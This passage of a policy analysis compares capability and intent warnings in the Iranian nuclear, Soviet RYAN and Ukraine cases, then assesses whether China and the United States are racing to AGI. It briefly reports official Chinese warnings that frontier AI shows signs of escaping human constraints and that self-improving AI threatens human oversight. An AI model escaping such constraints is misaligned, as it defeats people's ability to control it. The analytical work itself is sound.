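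## How the two kinds of warning performed in past cases

Nobody can yet check a tripwire on a national AI programme against a known outcome, so evidence on how such warnings perform comes from older rivalries. The public records of Iran's nuclear programme, the Soviet search for signs of a Western nuclear attack and Russia's build-up around Ukraine are detailed enough to compare what observers counted, what they concluded about intent and what turned out to be true.

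### Iran's nuclear programme

Iran is the closest past case to a numerical capability tripwire used alongside an intent tripwire. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium, while intelligence agencies tried to learn whether its Supreme Leader had ordered a bomb.

#### Enrichment and breakout time

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share by spinning uranium gas through linked groups of centrifuges called cascades. According to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), one nuclear weapon requires about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, which contains 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235. The table shows how much uranium would contain the same amount of uranium-235 at other enrichment levels.

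| Enrichment | Typical use | Uranium containing 22.5 kg of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | About 3,200 kg |
| 5% | Power reactor fuel | 450 kg |
| 20% | Research reactor fuel | 113 kg |
| 60% | Hardly any civilian use | 37.5 kg |
| 90% | Weapons | 25 kg |

Sixty per cent sounds like two-thirds of the way to 90, but by then the centrifuges have removed nearly all the unwanted material. Engineers measure the effort in separative work:

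S = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,800 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. Making the same amount from uranium already enriched to 60 per cent takes 44 kilograms of feed and only about 56 units, if the waste contains 20 per cent. A state that has enriched that much uranium to 60 per cent has therefore done about 99 per cent of the work.

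Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough material for one weapon. It is roughly the remaining enrichment work divided by the rate at which the state's centrifuges can do it, and it excludes the time needed to design, build and test the weapon.

Governments have set thresholds on these quantities. At the United Nations in September 2012, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line on a cartoon bomb to mark the point at which Iran would have enough 20 per cent enriched uranium to make one weapon after further enrichment. Many analysts put that at about 240 kilograms. Iran stayed below that amount, partly by converting some of its stock into oxide for reactor fuel, but kept installing centrifuges. American negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal used breakout time as their threshold and chose limits intended to keep it at a year or more.

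The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to abandon its limits a year later. By May 2025, inspectors had precise figures for Iran's uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that Iran had changed the feed at its underground Fordow plant in December 2024. The plant's output of uranium enriched to 60 per cent then rose to more than 34 kilograms a month. Fortune (2025) reported that Iran's total stock at that level reached 408.6 kilograms on 17 May, up from 274.8 in the agency's February report. At 44 kilograms per weapon, that was enough for nine, and Iran was adding nearly one weapon's worth a month.

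The inspectors knew much less about the centrifuges. Iran had stopped them from monitoring production in February 2021 and removed their surveillance equipment in June 2022. The IAEA concluded that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made. Breakout time depends on both uranium, which the inspectors could measure to a tenth of a kilogram, and centrifuges, about which they had only partial information.

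#### The 2007 estimate of intent

American intelligence agencies judged Iran's intent separately from its capability, and changed their minds about it. In 2005 they held with "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). According to Treverton's study for the CIA, *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (2013), a June 2007 draft of a new national estimate essentially repeated that judgement. New intelligence then led the analysts to start again, and they took particular care to check whether Iran had planted it. The estimate they finished in November had 140 pages, 1,500 source notes and an annex of alternative explanations.

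The estimate opened with a high-confidence judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. A footnote limited "nuclear weapons program" to weapon design and secret uranium work, which excluded the declared enrichment that most worried other governments. The analysts also judged, with moderate to high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option of a bomb. They kept their forecast that it could have enough highly enriched uranium for one perhaps in 2009 and more probably in the first half of the 2010s. Treverton points out that the whole programme could advance only as fast as Iran obtained this material, a fact the published summary omitted.

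President George W. Bush released the summary on 3 December 2007, and public debate focused on the halt in weapons work. Bush thought momentum for new sanctions faded as a result, and Iran's president called the estimate a "great victory". The finding about weapons work was accurate, but it made many people less worried about enrichment, which had continued.

US intelligence leaders repeated the finding until at least 2012. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters article in the Miami Herald, reports that US agencies and the IAEA still date the halt to 2003. Israel and some experts contend that Iran secretly preserved important parts of the effort.

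If the agencies are right, their public judgement of Iran's aims was out of date for about four years, while their capability forecast hardly needed to change. Critics asked how long the agencies would take to detect a restart if they had needed four years to detect a halt. According to Treverton, the analysts were not sure they would detect a restart quickly. The National Intelligence Council (2007), which produced the estimate, had noted that a ten-year outlook suited capabilities better than intentions.

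The halt was also a change in Iran's behaviour, and so a sign of commitment. But Iran's leaders could have stopped designing a weapon while still wanting one. People who treated the halt as proof of peaceful aims went further than the analysts had.

#### The two tripwires in 2025

In March 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard told the Senate that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon". *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025), an article by the Annenberg Public Policy Center's fact-checking project, reports that she also said Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had not authorised the programme he suspended in 2003. Jewish Insider quotes less reassuring parts of the same testimony, in which she said that Iran's uranium stock was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons and that a decades-old taboo on discussing such weapons in public was eroding.

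Israel and the United States had much the same evidence about Iran. CSIS describes shared intelligence on computer modelling, work with explosives and, by February 2025, a team of scientists exploring a faster and cruder route to a bomb. American analysts wanted more conclusive signs before they would say that Iran was building a weapon. Israeli agencies preferred early warning, especially after failing to foresee Hamas's attack of October 2023.

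The two governments also measured different capabilities. US analysts thought Iran needed one to two weeks to produce the uranium for a weapon and at least three months to build a deliverable one. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, estimated that Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. A tripwire set at "one month from a bomb" would have tripped if "bomb" meant the crude device in Mossad's estimate, but not if it meant the deliverable weapon in the US estimate.

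Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. Israel acted on Iran's capability and signs of weapons research, although American agencies had not detected an order to build a bomb, which was their test of intent. According to ABC News, President Trump said publicly that Tulsi Gabbard, his director of national intelligence, was wrong, while Gabbard insisted that they agreed. Evidence that Iran was weeks from having the material for a bomb did not show that it had decided to build one.

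No public evidence shows that Khamenei had given the order, and nobody can now find out whether he would have. Supporters of the strikes argue that waiting for proof of an order would have left too little time to act. Opponents can answer that Israel and the United States went to war over a decision Iran had not made. The two sides disagree more about which tripwire should have governed the response than about the evidence.

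#### After the strikes

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known working enrichment plants, and with them much of the warning system. Inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. CSIS estimated that if Iran still had access to this stock, it would need one to three months to produce enough material for one weapon. Installing nine cascades of hidden centrifuges might take six weeks, and enriching the uranium another five to ten days. If the stock was buried or destroyed, the estimate was at least six to twelve months.

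Before the strikes, US agencies thought Iran could produce the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. Afterwards, they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. The estimate was unchanged in May 2026, after two months of a second war that the United States and Israel had begun on 28 February. The new attacks had mainly hit conventional military targets, and the uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs.

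Gabbard wrote in her March 2026 testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild enrichment since the 2025 strikes (quoted in City News Dhaka, *Iran not rebuilding enrichment*). She left that passage out when speaking to the Senate, and Time (2026) reported her view that only the president could determine whether a threat was imminent. An intelligence agency that takes this position can still report on capability and intent, but it leaves the president to decide whether a tripwire has been crossed.

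The second war also made the old estimate of intent obsolete, because that estimate had depended on the decisions of one man, Khamenei, who was dead by the end of the first day. In July, Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that US agencies thought his son and successor was far more interested in nuclear weapons, preferably a warhead small enough for a long-range missile. Much of the evidence dated from before the war. Mojtaba Khamenei had been wounded and had not appeared or spoken in public since, so the agencies were relying largely on his prewar statements. iNews24, a South Korean outlet summarising the same report, adds that officials had seen no move to restart the nuclear programme, although Iran had taken centrifuges to an underground site at Pickaxe Mountain. Some US officials thought the move was an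 attempt to protect the equipment.

Iran's public statements do not settle whether it intends to build a bomb. In a memorandum signed with the United States in 2026, it reaffirmed a pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons. Mojtaba Khamenei approved the text but said he disagreed with it in principle, and each side has since accused the other of violating it. On 21 November, Naharnet's *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (2026) quoted Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi as saying that the doctrine had not changed "up to this point". Two weeks later he hinted that it might, according to *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (Ghanem, 2026). A government preparing to build a bomb could hint at a change, but so could one hoping to deter the next attack. *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (Zamirirad, 2026) describes Iran's policy as moving from calculated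 latency to calculated ambiguity, which would make such hints deliberately hard to interpret.

The capability evidence has not recovered. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refuses to discuss inspections while it faces threats of attack. A government that sabotaged a rival's data centres under MAIM could expect a similar loss of information, since the rival would have good reason to hide the replacements.

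### Operation RYAN and Able Archer 83

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the Soviet security service (the KGB), told its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a joint operation to find signs of a surprise attack. They called it RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

Much of what we know about the collection effort comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published many of the KGB's orders in *Instructions from the Centre* (1991). In February 1983, Moscow told its stations in NATO capitals to look for preparations that a government could not easily avoid making. In London, officers were to count the lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings at night and to watch for a blood drive. Moscow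 also wanted to know whether church leaders and bankers had received advance warning.

These were reasonable guesses about what would precede a war, but they were poor indicators because nearly all of them had common innocent causes. Lit windows, for example, could mean that cleaners were working. Moscow also asked for reports of changes in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid.

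A longer list of signs produces more false alarms. Suppose a list has 20 independent signs, each with a 10 per cent chance of appearing for an innocent reason in an ordinary month. The chance that at least one will appear is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, so an analyst who treats any sign as a warning will raise an alarm in most ordinary months.

Moscow's instructions also affected the reports it received. Gordievsky recalled that his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming, but reported the signs they had been told to find. Their superiors took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. The officers had no similar incentive to report that everything looked normal.

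The KGB had a capability measure too. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the White House, completed a secret review titled *The Soviet "War Scare"*. It described a KGB computer model that combined about 40,000 pieces of military, economic and political data into a single score for Soviet strength, with the United States fixed at 100. Soviet officials considered 60 safe, but by 1984 the model put the Soviet Union at 45. A falling score would make each ambiguous sign look more alarming, even though it could not show whether Washington meant to attack.

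East-West relations were very bad by the autumn of 1983. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and NATO was about to deploy American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. On the night of 8 November, according to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its stations in Western Europe an urgent message saying, wrongly, that American bases had gone on alert. Moscow suggested that the alert was either extra security after the recent bombing of US Marines in Beirut or preparation for a first strike. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland also raised their readiness.

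NATO was not preparing an attack, so every RYAN warning of one was a false alarm. Historians disagree about how close these warnings came to causing a war.

The advisory board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and it criticised American intelligence agencies for having dismissed the danger in 1984. Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian, argued in *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) that the Soviet fear was genuine. Those who share this view can point to the unusual military measures and to the effort the KGB put into RYAN, which would have been strange if its leaders had been feigning fear for propaganda.

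*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020), which draws largely on archives from the former Soviet bloc, rejects this account. It argues that RYAN was still at an early stage in 1983 and that Warsaw Pact intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise. *How Able Was "Able Archer"?* (Mastny 2009) also doubts that the exercise brought the two sides near to war. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that no attack was being prepared. If he is right, the Soviet bloc had a well-placed source whose reports could outweigh hundreds of observations of windows and cars.

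The sceptics have the better evidence about what Soviet-bloc intelligence knew, but their case is weaker on what a few ailing leaders in Moscow feared, because few records of their private conversations are public. The air units' raised readiness fits either account, since a cautious commander might take that step during a rival's nuclear exercise without expecting an attack. Either way, the list of signs did not distinguish an exercise from preparations for war. The dispute is over whether other sources and calmer judgement kept the false alarm from doing harm.

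### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, anyone could follow the build-up in commercial satellite images and videos of military trains. On 18 February the US ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe estimated that the force in and near Ukraine numbered 169,000 to 190,000, compared with about 100,000 at the end of January. The newer figure included Russian-backed separatists and internal security troops. Governments disagreed about details, but few denied that a very large force was there.

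The number of troops Russia gathered near Ukraine before the February 2022 invasion did not show what it planned to do with them. Russia might have wanted only to win concessions by threatening war, or to seize a little more of the Donbas region in eastern Ukraine. It had already gathered about 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, then announced a withdrawal, though it left much of the equipment behind. A tripwire set at 100,000 troops would have been triggered both times, but only the second build-up led to an invasion.

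The United States and Britain concluded that President Vladimir Putin intended a full invasion of Ukraine. *Road to war*, a Washington Post reconstruction (Harris, DeYoung and colleagues, 2022), reports that in October 2021 intelligence officials gave President Biden a detailed account of the Russian plan, based on satellite images, intercepted communications and human sources. In early December, American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive on several fronts with up to 175,000 troops. On 18 February 2022, Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack.

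Later signs of preparation supported that conclusion. In late January, American officials said that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border, a claim that a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied. The KGB had looked for a similar sign in London 40 years earlier. Blood has a short shelf life, so sending it to troops in the field is a much more specific sign than a public appeal for donors. There was also already evidence of an actual plan.

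France and Germany saw the same troops but doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that the French services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road. President Volodymyr Zelensky had also played down American warnings in January, partly because panic was damaging Ukraine's economy, so his public statements may not have matched what he privately expected.

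The United States judged Russia's capability much less accurately than its intent. US officials thought Kyiv might fall within days, but Russian forces never took the city and had retreated from the area around it by early April. French analysts judged more accurately how damaging an invasion would be for Russia, but they wrongly assumed that Putin expected the same damage and would be deterred by it.

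Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States had better access to intelligence than its allies, but this did not automatically persuade them. It shared many of its conclusions but could not show every ally the underlying sources. Some European officials also remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Few people in Moscow knew of the invasion plan, so an agent in the wrong Russian ministry could have honestly reported that there would be no war.

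### Comparing the errors

| Case | Judgement of capability | Judgement of intent | What proved true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2005 to 2007 | Enough uranium for a bomb perhaps by 2009, probably later | Determined to build weapons, until the agencies reversed this in 2007 | Weapons work had probably stopped in 2003 |
| Iran, 2025 | Weeks from enough weapons-grade uranium | No order to build a weapon | No public evidence of an order |
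| RYAN, 1983 | Soviet Union falling behind the United States | The West might be preparing a first strike | No attack was coming |
| Ukraine, US view | Kyiv might fall within days | Putin would invade | Russia invaded but failed to take Kyiv |
| Ukraine, French view | Conquest would be extremely costly | Full invasion unlikely | Russia invaded at great cost |

In these cases, observers with access were good at counting uranium and soldiers (gross capability, in Smith's terms) but much worse at predicting what a state could achieve with them (net capability). Similarly, AI analysts can count chips more easily than they can predict what models will be built with them. Iran also shows that a good count can quickly be lost once inspectors are shut out.

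Judgements of intent erred in both directions. RYAN produced false alarms, the French failed to foresee an invasion, and the American agencies took years to notice that Iran had stopped its weapons work. Errors about intent tended to be wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, whereas errors about capability were often a matter of degree. On this record, intent tripwires are less reliable than capability tripwires, particularly when they depend on circumstantial signs or on the watcher's idea of what a sensible rival would do.

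The best intent warnings came from sources close to the decision. The United States was right about Ukraine because it had evidence of the plan, and it corrected its view of Iran after obtaining new intelligence. An intent tripwire's reliability depends on this kind of access, which is rare and can end with one arrest or change of leader.

A capability tripwire can also be accurate without showing what a government intends to do. The counts of Russian soldiers in February 2022 and of Iranian uranium in May 2025 were already good enough, but they couldn't settle whether Russia would invade or Iran would build a weapon.

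Three chosen cases are too few to estimate an error rate. A type of tripwire that works only 37 per cent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of working in all three. The cases are also famous because something went wrong or nearly did. A fair test would include the many months in which troops exercised and went home, or a state enriched uranium for its reactors, to show how often each tripwire correctly gave no warning.

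Some judgements still cannot be checked against a known answer. Historians may eventually learn more about Moscow's fears in 1983, but they cannot establish from any archive what Khamenei would have done if Israel had waited. The release of secret evidence may also change the record of who knew what, as it did when the advisory board's review became public in 2015, 25 years after it was completed.

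The cases are also not independent. The failure over Iraqi weapons led American agencies to apply stricter standards to Iran in 2007, and Bush wondered whether they had overcorrected. The same failure made some Europeans distrust a correct American warning in 2022. Analysts might have read the same evidence differently if the most recent mistake had been a different one.

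## Reading one record in two ways: are China and the United States racing to AGI?

Historians can check the warnings about Iran, the Soviet Union and Ukraine against at least some of what followed, but nobody can yet do that for the claim that China and the United States are racing to AGI. Analysts who accept the claim and those who reject it work from largely the same public documents.

Part of their disagreement is about the word "race". It can mean that a country's companies are trying to build AGI, that its government hopes they will succeed, or that its government has ordered a crash programme. Leading companies in both countries say they are trying to build AGI. Their ambitions do not show that either government has ordered a crash programme, although writers often cite them as if they did.

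### The Chinese record, 2017 to 2025

China's State Council, the national cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. This plan may be the source of the 2030 date in US intelligence agencies' estimate of Chinese aims.

The plan also called for research on *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* translates the relevant phrase as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". In Chinese, as in English, "general" could describe either the intelligence or the models, so the phrase does not show that the plan's drafters had human-level AI in mind.

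Early spending did not point to AGI either. In a debate ChinaTalk staged in early 2025 over whether China was racing to AGI, the sceptic noted that China had spent only $300 million on an AI "megaproject", which ended up funding dozens of small research projects. Officials had cared more about facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with support from the city government and the national science and education ministries. Its founding director, the computer-vision researcher Song-Chun Zhu, set out to build agents with core human mental abilities. Ordinary industrial policy does not easily explain such an institute, so BIGAI is good evidence that some officials would fund AGI research. It is much weaker evidence of a crash programme, because a government can fund one institute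 even if it thinks success is unlikely.

China's top leaders first used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI) in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Politburo called for its development. Party newspapers often clarify such announcements afterwards, and a couple of months later a People's Daily article contrasted general AI with specialised AI and said general AI was still at an early stage. Based on this article, the sceptic in the ChinaTalk debate took the term to mean systems that can do several tasks, not machines that can outthink people.

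Even Chinese definitions of general AI can leave open whether China is pursuing AGI. In a passage translated by the newsletter High Capacity, general AI is "also known as strong AI", a label that usually implies human-like intelligence. The passage's example is a system that combines text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task. An analyst could cite the label as evidence of a bid for AGI or the example as evidence of interest in better chatbots.

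Local governments used the term freely. In May 2023 the city of Beijing promised to pool computing power, build open training datasets and explore new paths to general AI. Jamestown Foundation calls this the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable, but according to High Capacity the city simply meant "general AI". Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions for practical applications. The national industry ministry included general AI in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described involved data centres with 1,024 AI chips, about 1 per cent the size of the American clusters that ChinaTalk's sceptic compared them with.

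Larger sums followed in 2025. In January the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years. The money was also meant for robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-altitude aircraft, so it is weak evidence of a push for AGI.

In April, after the success of DeepSeek's R1, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must seize the advantage in AI. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, the expert who briefed that session, sees AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world. The Politburo therefore heard from someone interested in AGI, but this does not show that it adopted Zheng's goals.

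In August 2025 China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer products and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. The plan is central to the dispute because it can be read either as a substitute for a race to AGI or as part of one.

### The Five-Year Plan and the Qiushi article

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, made the term harder to dismiss. It asks researchers to "explore pathways" to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and separately promotes general-purpose large models (*tongyong da moxing*) and models for particular industries. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* gives this separation as the main reason to think the plan means AGI. If the drafters had meant only general-purpose models, they would have had little reason to list both.

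"Explore" is still a mild verb, and Qian adds that AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. He describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI without organising policy around its early arrival. The plan is good evidence that AGI has become an official research goal, but it does not show that officials consider the goal urgent or would sacrifice other aims to reach it.

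Other official outlets now treat AGI as a distinct subject too. *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence* (People's Daily, 2026), published in January, discussed AGI and superintelligence separately. *What Kind of AGI Do We Need?* (Fan, 2026), a November essay in the newspaper Guangming Daily, put the English abbreviation "AGI" beside the Chinese term. Fan, a researcher at an industry ministry centre, argued that society needs AGI whose actions people can observe, trace and restrain. An analyst who still translated the Chinese term as "general-purpose AI" every time would misread this essay.

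Laboratory leaders have spoken about AGI more directly and for longer. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has called it the company's destination, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said AGI was a certainty and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Such remarks also attract investors and staff. The head of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, described his own route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. Baidu's chief executive has said that nobody yet knows how to reach AGI.

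By 2026 several companies were discussing AI that improves itself. In June, *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported that in November Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie called self-improvement a critical path to AGI, but warned that it created new risks for human oversight.

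In mid-November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article signed Qing Yuan on the global governance of AI. *What Practical Challenges Face Global AI Governance?* (2026), which summarised the article on the journal's website later that month, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

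jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected reactions to the article. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Some Chinese readers understand *zhineng baofa* as a looser "intelligence burst", which need not mean a runaway cycle of self-improvement. Others might take the article as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy, and it does not call for slowing AI down.

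The warning is also a small part of the piece. In the summary on Qiushi's website, it is one sentence in a paragraph that also covers faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Other paragraphs discuss the unpredictability of AI agents, the gap between rich and poor countries, and differences in ethics. About twelve days after the original appeared, People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) celebrated driverless mining trucks and factory robots.

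The article is evidence that someone with access to the Party's main theoretical outlet takes very powerful AI seriously. The believer in the ChinaTalk debate argued that people who worry about extinction from AI must think AI that powerful is possible. But a government that believes in an intelligence explosion might race to control it, restrict research at home or seek an agreement abroad. The Qiushi sentence fits all three responses, so on its own it should barely change the estimated probability of a crash programme.

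### How the rival assessments use the evidence

In the Jamestown Foundation analysis, Johnson considers AGI a top-priority project within the Party's technology planning. Johnson argues that frontier research and the spread of AI through the economy support each other. Useful products bring in money and political support, while research frees China from dependence on foreign technology. On this view, AI Plus serves the pursuit of AGI, and people who see it as an alternative misunderstand how Chinese planning works.

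Johnson is right that China need not choose between pursuing AGI and modernising its economy. American companies also sell products while trying to build AGI. But almost any Chinese AI policy would fit the theory that China is doing both. If a grant for frontier research and a subsidy for factory software both count as evidence of a bid for AGI, neither shows whether a state is pursuing AGI or only wants a modern economy.

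The analysis also depends on generous readings of some texts. It presents a June 2025 meeting of the industry ministry as proof that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, but the term it quotes, *tongyong da moxing*, refers to general-purpose models, which the Five-Year Plan later listed separately from AGI. None of the phrases it quotes from AI Plus contains the term for AGI. It also finds AGI ambitions in Xi's 2018 speech on AI, though it acknowledges that Xi did not use the word.

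CSET reaches a similar conclusion from different evidence. Its analysts study research programmes and institutes, as they did for the watchboard, and find that China backs several routes to AGI at once. These include large language models, brain-inspired AI, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots and other machines. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes embodied AI as both a commercial project and a path to AGI.

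If CSET is right, a warning system built around giant training clusters could miss part of China's effort. But embodied AI is a poor sign of intent because it has an obvious economic use. Qian suggests that officials who support it are probably thinking about China's low birth rate and shrinking workforce, while scientists present their AGI research in the language of industrial policy to win that support. Officials who fund humanoid robots could then be helping an AGI programme they never intended to start.

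CSET has sometimes drawn stronger conclusions than its evidence allows. *Wuhan's AI Development*, which it published in May 2025, took DeepSeek's success as confirmation that China and the United States were racing to AGI, and attributed that goal to the national government as well as to companies. DeepSeek's success showed what one privately funded company could do, but it could not confirm what the government wanted.

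The opposing view is that China puts the spread of useful AI first. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in cars, phones and robots. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. The Wire China reports that most influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that leaders have not made it a national target. The Five-Year Plan includes exploring AGI, which weakens that last point but falls well short of making AGI a national target.

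ChinaTalk's sceptic has the best evidence in this group because it shows how people used scarce resources. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but their owners spread them across smaller sites, many of them underused. The believer replied that American export controls had left China short of chips. A shortage would explain why China had fewer chips than the United States, but it would also give a government racing to AGI a stronger reason to concentrate the ones it had.

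That observation is almost two years old, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger has since grown to a comparable scale. The useful question is now whether the owners of large Chinese sites use them for a single state project or rent them to many customers.

China's limits on chip imports are the strongest public evidence against a short race. Brookings reports that after the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing restricted purchases to favour Chinese chipmakers. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates, as described earlier, that large imports could bring China computing power years sooner than its own factories could. A government trying to reach AGI before anyone else would find those imports hard to give up.

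Suppose, with invented figures, that a government would restrict imports in 20 per cent of cases if it were running a crash programme, to avoid depending on a rival, and in 50 per cent if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.4, so restrictions would lower a 10 per cent starting probability of a crash programme to about 4 per cent. Import restrictions are less informative about a longer race, because a government that expected AGI in the 2030s might accept a slower start to build a chip industry that Washington could not cut off.

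Qian offers the best explanation of why official words mislead observers. Many Chinese scientists think AGI will require physical experience, so they may not describe software that improves itself as a step towards it. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its system had discovered more than 100 neural network designs in two days and fed records of its own work back into training. In February 2026 the developer MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. American observers would call this recursive self-improvement, but neither organisation used the term, so a tripwire that searched for it would have missed both. A local competition for business software might have set off a tripwire that searched for "AGI".

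These examples concern capability more than intent. A company that wants cheaper programming will automate it regardless of what its managers believe about AGI. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies may accept that AGI is coming without expecting superintelligence, which would also affect how much they fear losing control. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

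Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) tries to reconcile these views. It considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that the approach is "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides those in Silicon Valley, and perhaps it never will.

A mixed result is plausible for a state in which ministries, cities, scientists and companies want different things. It is less helpful to someone who has to set a tripwire, because nearly any new observation would fit it. CNAS more usefully points out that a state would gain power from AGI only by applying it to valuable tasks at an acceptable cost. A racing government would therefore still want AI in its factories and offices, so heavy spending on AI Plus does not rule out a race.

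The sceptics make the stronger case that China's leaders have not ordered a crash programme. No public evidence shows a single state laboratory taking over chips and researchers from the leading companies, and the import limits also suggest there is no such programme. But Jamestown and CSET make the stronger case that parts of the Chinese state want AGI and fund research towards it. Official language has moved closer to their view since early 2025, though mostly in speeches and plans. The travel limits on researchers are a more burdensome step than speeches or plans, but they have other good explanations.

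### The United States as seen from Beijing

A Chinese analyst who relied on words alone would find a stronger case against the United States. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* quotes the recommendation as describing a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. None of the Chinese policy texts discussed above is as explicit.

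The commission can recommend a programme but cannot fund one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the recommendation as part of a growing demand for government involvement, and considers who should own such a project, how to pay for it and how to protect it from spies. It says that private American laboratories could be right to believe they are close to superintelligence, and that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all of them. An analyst in Beijing would want to know whether any official had acted on such proposals. The study of a central US project in Harrigan's amendment would be only weak evidence that one had.

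The Genesis Mission came closer to a real programme. President Trump's order of 24 November 2025 set out to combine federal scientific data, the national laboratories' computers and automated experimental facilities, with technology companies as partners. The mission aims to use AI for research in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The administration compared the effort to the Manhattan Project.

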